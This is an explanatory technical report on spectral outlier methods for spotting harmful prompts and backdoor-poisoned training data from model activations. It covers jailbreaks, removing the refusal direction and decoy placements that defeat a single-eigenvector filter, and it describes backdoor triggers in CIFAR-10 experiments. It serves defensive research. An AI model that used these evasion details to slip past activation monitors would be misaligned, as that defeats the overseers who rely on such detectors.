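# Spectral outlier methods for detecting harmful inputs in model activations

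## What it means to look for outliers in a model's activations

Spectral outlier methods are statistical procedures for finding a small group of unusual vectors in a large collection. They compute the directions in which the collection varies most, then score each vector by how far it lies from the average along those directions. The mathematics comes from robust statistics, which studies how to make accurate estimates when some of the data is corrupt. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) applied it to neural networks to find training images that an attacker had tampered with. Researchers have since tried related procedures on prompts to language models, hoping that a request for help with a cyberattack will produce activations that stand out from those of ordinary requests.

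### From a prompt to a vector

A language model splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer keeps a running vector at every token position, to which each layer adds its output. This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. A layer has two parts: attention, which moves information from one token position to another, and a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately. In the equation that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives for a single position, with the symbols simplified,

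hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the vector after layer l, and aₗ and fₗ are what attention and the feed-forward network contribute at that layer.

An activation is the vector a researcher reads from a model at one layer and one token position. It can have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) examines 12 small models whose activations have between 896 and 2,048 dimensions.

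A prompt of fifty tokens yields fifty vectors per layer, and a detector usually needs one. The common choice is the last token's vector, because attention has by then carried information there from the rest of the prompt. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) uses it for this reason. Another option is max-pooling, which takes the largest value in each dimension across the tokens. Detection also depends on the layer. In the Qwen2.5 models, Llorente-Saguer could separate harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly at layer 22 by projecting onto a single direction, but the same procedure did much worse at most earlier layers. He used labelled prompts to help choose the layer, and a defender may not have them.

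### Mean, covariance and the top eigenvector

One activation from each of n prompts makes a cloud of n points. Two dimensions are enough to show what a spectral method does with it. Suppose four harmless prompts have the activations (2, −2), (−2, 2), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Their mean is (0, 0). Each coordinate has a variance of 2.5, and the covariance between the two coordinates is −1.5, which means that when one is high the other tends to be low. The covariance matrix holds these numbers:

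| | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| Second coordinate | −1.5 | 2.5 |

An eigenvector of this matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The amount of stretch, called the eigenvalue, equals the variance of the points along that direction. Here the direction (1, −1) has variance 4 and (1, 1) has variance 1, so (1, −1) is the top eigenvector. The full list of eigenvalues is called the spectrum, which is why these methods are called spectral.

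Now add a fifth prompt, a harmful one, at (5, 5). The share of harmful inputs in the set, the contamination rate ε, is 20%. The difference between the harmful and harmless averages, the mean gap Δ, is (5, 5). The mean of all five points moves to (1, 1). The variance along (1, −1) falls to 3.2, while the variance along (1, 1) jumps to 8.8. The top eigenvector has swung through a right angle and now lies along the gap. Subtracting the mean from each point, projecting the result on the top eigenvector (scaled to length one) and squaring gives an outlier score:

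| Activation | After subtracting the mean | Outlier score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | (1, −3) | 2 |
| (−2, 2) | (−3, 1) | 2 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | (−2, −2) | 8 |
| (5, 5), harmful | (4, 4) | 32 |

The harmful prompt has the highest score by a wide margin, and the calculation used no labels. If that prompt had been at (2, 2), the variance along (1, 1) would be only 2.08, the top eigenvector would stay at (1, −1), and the harmful prompt would score zero while two harmless ones scored 8. The gap would still exist, but it would be smaller than the ordinary variation among harmless prompts, so a method that relies on the top eigenvector alone would remove the wrong points. Tran and colleagues proved that this failure cannot occur when ε and Δ satisfy a certain condition.

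Researchers usually get the same direction from a singular value decomposition (SVD). They stack the centred activations as the rows of a matrix M, with one row per prompt, and factor it as M = USVᵀ. The first column of V, the top right singular vector, is the top eigenvector of the covariance matrix, also called the first principal component. Squaring a singular value and dividing by n gives the corresponding eigenvalue. In the five-point example, the largest singular value is √44, or about 6.6, which gives the eigenvalue 44/5 = 8.8 found above.

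Real networks can show the same jump. When Tran and colleagues added tampered pictures of planes, labelled as birds, to the genuine bird pictures in an image training set, the largest singular value for the bird class rose from 1,194 to 1,613, and the second largest rose from 1,116 to 1,207.

### Backdoors, harmful prompts and jailbreaks

An outlier is only an unusual point, and inputs can be unusual for different reasons. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model through poisoned training data and later sets off with a trigger in the input. In one example from Tran and colleagues, the trigger is a single brown pixel in the middle of a photograph of a car, which the attacker labels as a cat. They found that as few as 250 poisoned images, 5% of the chosen class, could make a network misclassify close to 90% of test images that carried a trigger, while its accuracy on clean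 images stayed at the normal 92–93%. The brown pixel is harmless in itself and matters because the network has learned to associate it with the wrong label.

A harmful prompt is a request that a safety-trained model should refuse, such as a plain question about how to carry out a particular attack on a database. It differs from a harmless prompt in its content, and it contains no trigger or disguise.

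A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around a model's refusal. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report from the US standards agency NIST, classes it in its glossary as an attack by the system's own user, intended to circumvent restrictions on what the model outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a jailbreak in which the attacker scatters the words of a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and asks the model to reassemble them, so much of the prompt is ordinary code.

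Some evidence suggests that plain harmful prompts and jailbreaks also differ in a model's activations. Zhang and colleagues subtracted the activations of harmless prompts from those of harmful prompts and of jailbreaks, and found a shared component, which they call the toxic concept. Jailbreaks had a further component, the jailbreak concept, which pushed the model towards compliance. *HARC* (2026) reports that in certain layers of two models, the direction associated with harmfulness diverges from the refusal direction. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had shown that removing the refusal direction could stop a model refusing. A detector might therefore catch jailbreaks by their framing and miss plain harmful requests, or do the opposite, so success on one is weak evidence of success on the other. It might also flag a harmless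 prompt in a rare language, because that is unusual too.

### What the defender has to compare against

Methods also differ in what they assume the defender already knows. With an unlabelled mixture, the defender has a set of inputs and suspects that some are bad, but doesn't know which. Tran and colleagues studied a case of this, in which the user must clean a training set received from an outside source. The five-point example is another case, because normal and abnormal points both contribute to the mean and covariance, and the method must then separate the two.

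A defender with a reference set of inputs known to be harmless can measure normal variation in activations before anything suspicious arrives. This suits a chatbot operator who must judge prompts one at a time. But harmless examples show only how harmless prompts differ from one another, not the direction in which harmful prompts will differ from them.

Labelled examples of harmful and harmless inputs remove that difficulty, since the defender can compute the gap between them directly or train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as its input. Such probes are already in use. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in Google's Gemini, and Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe-based system on live traffic to Anthropic's Claude. This report uses labelled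 probes as a comparison, because they show how much information about harm can be found in the activations with labels, and so how much a method without labels leaves unused.

A method that uses an SVD can still rely on labelled data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, apply an SVD to the differences between activations they have already sorted into harmful and harmless, and they calibrate their detector on 30 known jailbreaks.

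### Measuring a detector when harm is rare

Every detector discussed here produces a score, and researchers mostly summarise the scores with two numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 0.5 for chance performance and 1 for a perfect ranking. TPR at 1% FPR (true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate) is the share of harmful inputs that score above a threshold set so that 1% of harmless inputs also exceed it.

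A detector can have a high AUROC but a low TPR at 1% FPR. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, and measured an AUROC of 0.939 but a TPR at 1% FPR of only 0.304. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including those no operator would accept, such as ones that flag half of all harmless prompts. Near the top of the scale, a small gain in AUROC can accompany a large gain in TPR at 1% FPR. On four models, Llorente-Saguer compared last-token activations from bare prompts with those from prompts in the model's normal chat format. The chat format raised mean AUROC from 0.972 to 0.993, and TPR at 1% FPR from 0.693 to 0.908.

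Prevalence is the reason to care about the second number. Take 100,000 prompts of which 0.5% are harmful: 500 harmful and 99,500 harmless. At a 1% false-positive rate the detector raises 995 false alarms whatever else it does. If it catches 5% of the harmful prompts, that adds 25 correct alarms, and 25 out of 1,020 is about 2.5%. If it catches 80%, there are 400 correct alarms out of 1,395, or about 29%. In general,

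share of alarms that are correct = ε × TPR / (ε × TPR + (1 − ε) × FPR)

The 5% and 80% are realistic figures. With 100 labelled examples of each class, Llorente-Saguer's best method reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 and a mean TPR at 1% FPR of 0.797 across the 12 models. His two detectors built from harmless examples alone had a TPR below 0.05 at the same FPR on every model. These estimates are somewhat rough because his test set has 750 harmless prompts, so the 1% threshold depends on the seven or eight that score highest. For one model, the 95% confidence interval on the labelled method's TPR runs from 0.455 to 0.840. The gap between the two groups of methods is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty.

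The 0.5% is an assumption, and the true figure depends heavily on what counts as harmful. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations between people and public chatbots, contains toxic user messages in 6.8% to 9.7% of conversations, depending on the detection tool, but it counts rudeness as toxic. At a prevalence of 8%, about 87% of the alarms from the detector that catches 80% of harmful inputs would be correct. Requests for help with serious attacks are presumably much rarer than rude remarks, so a smaller share of alarms for them would be correct.

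If 0.5% of prompts are harmful, a detector that catches all of them but has a 1% false-positive rate will still be wrong in about two-thirds of its flags. Operators therefore aim for a lower false-positive rate. The full system of Cunningham and colleagues refused 0.05% of production queries, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. Its first-stage probe flagged about 5.5% of traffic, which was tolerable because a flag only sent the exchange to a second classifier. When setting their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

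A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless inputs the researcher picked. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model processes. A standard probe had an AUROC near 1.00 on the usual test, but it flagged a median of 80% of clean inputs matched to the attacks and 98% of harmless look-alikes. Llorente-Saguer found a simpler flaw in his own data. The harmful prompts in one popular collection all end in a full stop and the harmless ones in another mostly do not, so punctuation alone separated them with an AUROC above 0.99 until he removed it.

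### The argument for spectral detection

Tran and colleagues had a reason to expect their method to work on backdoors. The trigger by itself predicts the label the attacker chose, so training tends to amplify it, and the poisoned examples drift away from the clean ones inside the network. They suggested that this presents "a certain barrier" to anyone designing an undetectable attack. Nobody has trained a trigger into an ordinary harmful prompt, and for prompts each step of the argument needs its own evidence. There are four premises:

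1. Harmful inputs are a minority of the set under inspection, so that ε is well below one half.
2. Their activations lie, on average, at some distance from those of harmless inputs, so that Δ is not close to zero.
3. This gap contributes enough variance to dominate the spectrum, ahead of harmless differences such as topic, length or language.
4. An attacker who knows the method cannot remove the gap without also ruining the attack.

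## Why a hidden minority shows up in the top eigenvector

A small group of bad data points can move an average a long way, but only if the points lie far out in roughly the same direction. Such points also raise the variance in that direction, so the top eigenvector tends to point towards them. Statisticians first used this fact to protect averages from corrupt data. Tran and colleagues used it to find the corrupt points themselves, which is harder and requires stricter conditions.

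### Averages under contamination

The standard description of partly corrupt data goes back to Huber's *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, a 1964 paper reprinted in 1992. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits it with the first encompassing mathematical definitions of what it means for a statistical model to be only approximately valid. In Huber's contamination model, every data point comes from a mixture

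F = (1 − ε)D + εW

where D is the distribution of ordinary data and W can be anything at all. For prompts, D would describe the activations of harmless inputs and W those of harmful ones. Whoever chooses W cannot see the ordinary points or delete any of them. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, work with a harsher version called strong contamination, in which an adversary inspects the whole sample and then replaces up to a share ε of it. Huber's model suits a stream of prompts from users who cannot see one another's messages. The harsher one is closer to the position of a poisoner who has a copy of the training set.

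Under either model, ε must be below one half. Bahng and Zhang (2026) explain why in their MIT lecture notes, *Robust Statistics*. If two distributions have different means, an adversary who controls half the sample can turn data from either one into the same even mixture of both, and then no procedure can tell which half is genuine. The assumption that harmful inputs are a minority is therefore mathematically necessary for the method, though it is also a guess about traffic.

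In one dimension, if the ordinary data follows a bell curve, a small share ε of bad points can shift the median by only about ε standard deviations, however far out they lie. Contamination is harder to handle in high dimensions. When data has variance 1 in each of d dimensions, a typical point lies about √d from the mean, which is 64 for d = 4,096. If an adversary puts 5% of the points at that same distance, all in one direction, they move the mean by 0.05 × 64 = 3.2 standard deviations, even though none of them is unusually far from the centre. Taking the median of each coordinate separately can still leave an error that grows with √d, as Diakonikolas and Kane explain. The Tukey median avoids this growth, but computing it is NP-hard, so nobody expects a fast exact algorithm. According to the textbook chapter *Efficient High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation*, for several decades statisticians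 had to choose between exponential running time and dimension-dependent error.

In 2016, two groups independently reduced or removed the error's dependence on dimension by looking for the bad points' influence in the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) gave the first efficient algorithms whose error does not depend on the dimension. *Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) gave an algorithm whose error grows only with the square root of the dimension's logarithm, and their program handled 5,000 points in 500 dimensions in a couple of seconds on a laptop.

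### How the filter works

The reasoning behind the filter algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues takes only a few lines. Suppose that a share ε of bad points moves the mean by δ in some direction. Since only a share ε of the data is doing the moving, the average bad point must lie at least δ/ε out in that direction. The bad points then add at least

ε × (δ/ε)² = δ²/ε

to the variance there. If ε is 5% and the mean has moved by half a standard deviation, the average bad point lies 10 standard deviations out and the variance rises by about 5, where clean data would have a variance of 1. To avoid raising the variance, the bad points would have to leave the mean roughly where it was.

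University of Washington's *Filtering from spectral signatures* (2025), a set of lecture notes, sets out the algorithm in a form that fits in five steps:

1. Give every point the same weight.
2. Compute the weighted mean and covariance matrix, and find the top eigenvector and its eigenvalue.
3. If the eigenvalue is below a fixed limit, chosen from the variance expected of clean data, stop and report the weighted mean.
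4. Otherwise, score each point by its squared distance from the mean along the top eigenvector.
5. Multiply each point's weight by 1 − (its score ÷ the highest score), which removes the highest-scoring point entirely, and go back to step 2.

The five-point example from the previous section shows one round of filtering. The four harmless points scored 2, 2, 0 and 8, and the harmful one scored 32. Step 5 sets the harmless weights to 0.94, 0.94, 1 and 0.75 and the harmful weight to zero, so the harmless points lose about 0.38 in total while the harmful point loses 1. The mean moves from (1, 1) to about (0.07, 0.07), close to the true harmless mean of (0, 0). The largest variance falls from 8.8 to 4.1, close to the variance of 4 that the harmless points had in their widest direction before filtering. With a limit of 5, the filter would now stop.

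The notes contain a proof that the bad points lose more weight than the good ones in every round if ε is at most 10% and the clean data has limited variance in every direction. The weighted sum of the scores equals the top eigenvalue. When that eigenvalue exceeds the limit, the good points contribute less than half of the sum, so the bad points contribute more than half. The final estimate lies within a constant times √ε of the clean mean.

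Practical performance depends heavily on how the user sets the limits. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) reports that a naive implementation of the 2016 algorithm removed no outliers in many realistic scenarios because many of its steps were too conservative. A tuned version worked on real data and scaled to hundreds of dimensions.

The algorithm's repetition also matters. Lai and colleagues describe how an adversary can make the top eigenvector useless for finding the shift in the mean. The adversary places a tenth of the bad points as decoys at two opposite extremes along one line, and puts the rest together at a nearer point in a perpendicular direction. The decoys cancel out in the mean but add a lot of variance. With 4,096 dimensions and ε at 5%, the decoys make up 0.5% of the data. At 64 standard deviations on either side, they add about 20 to the variance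 along their line. The other 4.5%, at 15 standard deviations, add about 10 along theirs. The top eigenvector therefore lies along the decoys' line. The filter removes the decoys, recomputes the covariance and finds the larger group in a later round. A procedure that computes the eigenvector only once, as Tran and colleagues do for each class of training images, would remove the decoys but miss most of the other bad points.

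### The covariance of a mixture

The argument behind the filter is about shifts in the mean. We need the covariance matrix of the mixture to determine when the top eigenvector will point toward a hidden group.

Write μ_D and μ_W for the averages of harmless and harmful activations, Σ_D and Σ_W for their covariance matrices, and Δ = μ_W − μ_D for the mean gap. The average of the mixture is

μ_F = (1 − ε)μ_D + εμ_W = μ_D + εΔ

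So the harmless average lies at −εΔ from the overall mean, and the harmful average lies at (1 − ε)Δ from it. The spread of each group around the overall mean is its own covariance plus a term for this offset:

- harmless: Σ_D + ε²ΔΔᵀ
- harmful: Σ_W + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ

Here ΔΔᵀ is the matrix that multiplies every coordinate of Δ by every other. Along a direction v of length one, it contributes (v·Δ)² to the variance. Weighting the two groups by 1 − ε and ε gives ΔΔᵀ a total coefficient of (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)², which simplifies to ε(1 − ε). The covariance matrix of the mixture is therefore

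Σ_F = (1 − ε)Σ_D + εΣ_W + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

We can check the formula against the five-point example, where ε is 0.2, Δ is (5, 5) with squared length 50, and the harmless variance along (1, 1) is 1. The formula gives a variance along (1, 1) of 0.8 × 1 + 0.16 × 50 = 8.8, the value found before. Along (1, −1) the gap contributes nothing, so the formula gives 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is also correct.

The gap's contribution to the variance is proportional to ε(1 − ε), so a rarer harmful group is harder to detect in the spectrum. But a rarer group also lies further from the overall mean than the majority does, which helps an outlier score separate the two. At ε = 5%, the harmful average is 19 times as far from the overall mean as the harmless average. At 50%, the gap would add the most variance, but both averages would be equally far from the overall mean and an outlier score could not separate them.

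*Automatic sparse PCA for high-dimensional data* (2022) starts from the same matrix and gives a condition for the top eigenvector to line up with the gap Δ. As the dimension grows, the angle between them shrinks to zero if the largest variance within each group becomes negligible compared with the squared length of Δ. Real data sets have a fixed number of dimensions and plenty of variation within each group, so a defender needs to know how large the gap must be for the two to line up closely enough.

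### How large the gap must be

Tran and colleagues first define what success means. Let v be the top eigenvector of Σ_F. They call D and W ε-spectrally separable if some threshold t > 0 satisfies both of these conditions:

- for x drawn from D, the probability that |v·(x − μ_F)| > t is less than ε
- for x drawn from W, the probability that |v·(x − μ_F)| < t is less than ε

This guarantee is weaker than it may appear. If 500 of 10,000 prompts are harmful, ε is 5%, and the definition allows up to 25 harmful prompts to fall below the threshold t and up to 475 harmless ones to exceed it. Flagging everything above t would catch at least 475 harmful prompts, but about half of the flags could be false alarms. This tradeoff is good for cleaning a training set, where losing a few hundred sound examples does little harm, but worse for an operator who refuses every flagged prompt.

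Their Lemma 3.1 gives a sufficient condition. If neither D nor W has variance above σ² in any direction, and

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

then D and W are ε-spectrally separable. At ε = 5% the squared gap must be at least 120σ², which makes the gap about 11σ. At ε = 0.5% it must be about 35σ.

With a 5% minority, the mixture's variance along the gap Δ is at least 0.05 × 0.95 × 120σ² = 5.7σ². The top eigenvector v has at least as much variance as any other direction, and ordinary variation accounts for at most σ² of it. The gap must account for at least the remaining 4.7σ², so 0.0475 × (v·Δ)² is at least 4.7σ². This means |v·Δ| is at least 9.9σ, so nearly all of the 11σ gap lies along v.

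We can use Chebyshev's inequality to place the threshold. At most 1/k² of any distribution lies more than k standard deviations from its mean, and setting k to 1/√ε, or 4.47, makes that share 5%. The harmless average lies 0.5σ from the overall mean along v, so fewer than 5% of harmless points lie beyond a threshold at 0.5σ + 4.47σ = 4.97σ. The harmful average lies at 9.45σ, which is 4.48σ above the threshold, so fewer than 5% of harmful points fall below it.

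The margin in the last step is very thin. Tran and colleagues drop a term of size 2ε|v·Δ| from their proof, which makes the margin look wider. With the term restored, the constant 6 is barely large enough at 5% contamination, and the same argument requires a larger gap at higher rates. The omission doesn't affect the conclusion at the low rates that matter most for prompts.

Another weakness of the lemma is that it can require a larger gap than the defender needs, because Chebyshev's inequality covers every distribution with a given variance. If activations were normally distributed along v, fewer than one in 100,000 would lie more than 4.47σ from their mean, and a much smaller gap would be enough.

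The dependence on 1/√ε is harder to remove, because harmless data can also contain a small, distant cluster. Bahng and Zhang give an example in which a cluster of genuine data, making up a share ε of the total, sits at distance σ/√ε from the rest. It adds only about σ² to the variance, so the assumption on D allows it. The cluster could be 4.5σ away at ε = 5% and 14σ away at ε = 0.5%. In a set of prompts, it might consist of ordinary questions in an uncommon language. Someone who knows only that harmless variance is at most σ² cannot distinguish such a cluster from an equally rare group of harmful prompts at the same distance. A rarer harmful group must therefore lie further out to be recognisable, because a harmless group of the same size could also lie further out.

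These gaps are small beside the total variation in a high-dimensional activation. *Kernelised covariance matrices, dimension reduction and imbalanced spectral clustering* (2026) uses "weak separation" to mean that two centres are closer together than the typical noise length of one observation. With variance σ² in each of 4,096 dimensions, that length is 64σ, so gaps of 11σ and 35σ both count as weak. If the activations are Gaussian, the squared distance of a harmless activation from its mean is about 4,096σ², with a standard deviation of about 90σ². An 11σ gap at ε = 5% adds about 108σ² for a harmful activation, little more than one standard deviation. Ranking prompts by their total distance from the mean would give an AUROC of about 0.80. Projecting them on the direction of the gap would separate the two groups almost perfectly, so the advantage of a spectral method comes from finding that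 direction.

### One harmless direction can hide the gap

In the lemma, σ² is the largest variance in any direction, not the typical variance. The difference between the two can determine whether the method works.

Suppose that harmless activations have variance 1 in every direction except one, which tracks the language of the prompt and has variance 100. Then σ is 10, and the lemma requires a gap of 110 at ε = 5%, or 346 at ε = 0.5%. Let 5% of the prompts be harmful, with the same variances as the harmless ones, and let the gap be 30, at right angles to the language direction. The variance along the gap is 1 + 0.0475 × 900, or about 44, which is less than the 100 along the language direction, so the top eigenvector tracks language. If harmful and harmless prompts have the same mix of languages, projecting on that eigenvector separates them no better than chance.

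A probe trained on labels would easily separate the two groups, because they are 30 standard deviations apart along the gap. The gap would have to exceed about 46 standard deviations to become the top direction at ε = 5%, and about 141 at ε = 0.5%. The second eigenvector does point along the gap here, but a defender without labels can't know that it is the important one. Tran and colleagues give high variance as the reason their method fails on raw images but works on a network's internal activations.

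The lemma also limits the variance of the harmful group, but harmful prompts may be very diverse. If requests about malware, weapons and fraud each moved activations in a different direction, the average gap would understate how unusual each of them was. If ten kinds of harmful prompt each made up 0.5% of the set, and each was displaced by 11σ at right angles to the others, every kind would add only 0.6σ² to the variance in its own direction. If all ten shared one direction, they would add 5.7σ² to it. An iterative filter has a related difficulty because it uses only the top eigenvector in each round. According to the University of Washington notes, when an adversary spreads bad points over many perpendicular directions, the filter has to handle each direction separately.

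Spread among the harmful prompts can also help reveal them. If half lay at +11σ and half at −11σ along one line, the mean gap would be zero and the lemma would not apply. They would still add about 6σ² to the variance along that line, so the top eigenvector could point along it. The lemma gives a sufficient but not necessary condition for separating the groups.

### What a finite sample adds

So far we have assumed that the defender has unlimited data and so knows the covariance matrix exactly. When there are about as many dimensions as prompts, sampling noise alone produces large eigenvalues. For example, if 3,000 harmless prompts have activations with 4,096 dimensions and a true variance of σ² in every direction, the true eigenvalues are all equal, but the eigenvalues computed from the sample vary widely.

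The Marchenko–Pastur law describes their spread. With d dimensions and n samples, the non-zero eigenvalues fill a range, known as the bulk, whose upper edge is

σ²(1 + √(d/n))²

For d = 4,096 and n = 3,000, the upper edge is 4.70σ². Pure noise would therefore produce a top eigenvalue of 4.7 times the average variance, so an eigenvalue of that size is not evidence of a hidden group.

A real gap has to rise above this bulk. In *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) studied data whose true variance is 1 in all but a few directions. They showed that the top sample eigenvalue separates from the bulk only if one of the exceptional variances exceeds 1 + √(d/n). Below that point, the top eigenvalue sits at the edge of the bulk, just as it would without any exceptional direction. Researchers call this value the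 BBP threshold, after the three authors.

Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions, and they conjectured that the same threshold holds for real-valued data. Bloemendal and Virág (2010), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, proved the conjecture for a single exceptional direction. *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context* (2009) credits Baik and Silverstein with results for non-Gaussian data when dimensions and samples grow in proportion.

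In a mixture with equal ordinary variation in all directions, the variance along the gap is σ² + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖². The gap is therefore visible in the spectrum only if

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > σ²√(d/n)

The table gives the smallest visible gap for activations with 4,096 dimensions, next to the gap that Lemma 3.1 requires.

| Contamination rate | Harmful prompts among 3,000 | Smallest visible gap, 3,000 prompts | Smallest visible gap, 30,000 prompts | Gap required by Lemma 3.1 |
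|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 5.0σ | 2.8σ | 11.0σ |
| 1% | 30 | 10.9σ | 6.1σ | 24.5σ |
| 0.5% | 15 | 15.3σ | 8.6σ | 34.6σ |

Collecting ten times as many prompts reduces the smallest visible gap by a factor of only 1.8. If harmful prompts become ten times rarer, the smallest visible gap grows by a factor of about 3, and a defender would need roughly a hundred times as many prompts in total to offset the increase.

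Just above the threshold, the top eigenvector is still a poor guide to the gap. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* quotes a formula from Johnstone and Lu for the squared cosine of the angle between the true and estimated directions. If c is d/n and ω is ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²/σ², the squared cosine tends to

(ω² − c) / (ω² + cω)

when ω² is larger than c, and to zero otherwise. Take 3,000 prompts and ε = 5% again. At a gap of 6σ the formula gives 0.30, an angle of about 57 degrees, and the top eigenvalue is about 4.9σ², barely above the edge of the bulk at 4.7σ². At 11σ the squared cosine is 0.77 and the top eigenvalue is about 8.3σ². *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) calls this failure to converge on the true direction eigenvector inconsistency, and describes it as perhaps the least recognised of the problems that high dimensions cause for principal component analysis.

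Tran and colleagues also prove a finite-sample version of their lemma. It requires a squared gap of at least 10σ²/ε, which means a gap of about 14σ at ε = 5%, and a number of samples proportional to d log n/ε. Even without the logarithm and the unknown constant, d/ε is about 82,000 for 4,096 dimensions at ε = 5%, and about 819,000 at 0.5%. A set of 3,000 prompts is far too small for the guarantee to apply, though the method may still work on it.

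The figures in the table assume that activations vary equally in every direction, which real activations do not. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices*, show that a threshold also exists for other kinds of noise, and that its value depends on the noise's spectrum. If activations hardly vary in most of the 4,096 directions, the effective dimension is lower and sampling noise is less of a problem. A few strongly varying directions make detection harder, for the reason given in the language example.

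### Estimating, detecting and identifying

Diakonikolas and colleagues aim to recover the mean of the clean data, for which many outliers do not matter. Diakonikolas and Kane write that in high dimensions nobody can identify the outliers one by one, even when they move the mean significantly. If the bad points lie in random directions at an ordinary distance from the centre, it may be impossible in principle to tell them from good ones. Their effects on the mean then largely cancel, so the statistician can leave them in.

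University of Washington's *Spectral signatures and efficient certifiability* (2025), an earlier lecture in the same course, includes a proof that when the top eigenvalue is small, the computed mean must be close to the clean one. A small top eigenvalue therefore certifies the mean, but the set can still contain harmful inputs. For example, if 5% of prompts are harmful and their activations are displaced by 3σ, they shift the mean by only 0.15σ and add about 0.4σ² to the variance.

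Detecting whether a set is contaminated at all is a separate problem, because it requires knowing what the top eigenvalue would be without contamination. The theorems assume this is known by fixing σ², but a defender who has only an unlabelled mixture cannot easily tell whether a large eigenvalue reflects an attack or an unusual mix of topics. *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) shows that when data contains many Gaussian clusters, recovering information about them is possible in principle even below the BBP spectral threshold, though the paper's conjecture is that no efficient algorithm can do it.

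A safety filter needs to identify individual harmful prompts, which can fail even when there is enough data to detect that a harmful group exists. Suppose ε is 5% and the gap is only 1σ. With 4,096 dimensions, the gap becomes visible in the spectrum at about 1.8 million prompts, so a large operator could establish that its traffic contained a hidden group. Suppose the operator also knows the exact direction of the gap, and each group's activations follow a bell curve along it. The two groups still overlap heavily, with an AUROC of 0.76. At a 1% false-positive rate, the operator would catch about 9% of the harmful prompts, and collecting more traffic would not raise that figure.

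## Finding poisoned training examples by their spectral signature

The theory applies to a set of vectors, but a poisoned training set usually consists of photographs or text. To get vectors, Tran and colleagues first trained a network on the poisoned data and then examined its activations. The network learns the backdoor during this training, and in their account that makes the poisoned images stand out. The defender discards this first network afterwards.

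### The algorithm

The defender needs the training set, an untrained network, a choice of layer and an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Train the network on the whole training set, poison included.
2. Take one class at a time, and record the activation of every example that carries its label.
3. Subtract the class average from each activation, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix M.
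4. Find v, the top right singular vector of M.
5. Score each example by the square of its centred activation's projection on v.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples from the class, taking 1.5 times the assumed maximum number of poisoned ones.
7. After doing this for every class, retrain the network from a new random start on what remains.

Analyzing each class separately keeps the differences between classes, such as birds and trucks, out of the covariance matrix. It also makes the poisoned images a larger share of the data being analyzed. In a training set with ten classes of 5,000 images, 250 poisoned images with the same label are about 5% of that class but only 0.5% of the whole set.

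In step 6, the defender accepts losing some clean data because clean examples may outscore poisoned ones. With a limit of 250, the defender removes 375 images from each of the ten classes. Even if these include all the poisoned images, 3,500 clean images are lost too, or 7% of the genuine data. Far fewer are lost if the defender knows which class to clean. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020) note in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* that the original experiments assumed the defender knew this.

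### Results on CIFAR-10

Those experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes, and a ResNet, a common type of image classifier. Tran and colleagues chose four pairs of classes by hand, such as planes labelled as birds and cars labelled as cats, and another four at random. The trigger was a single pixel, an X shape or an L shape, with a random colour and position. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the genuine images of the target class.

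The table shows some of their results. Attack success is how often the network assigns test images carrying the trigger to the attacker's class. The last column shows how often a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake.

| Target class | Poisoned images added | Attack success before removal | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
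| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

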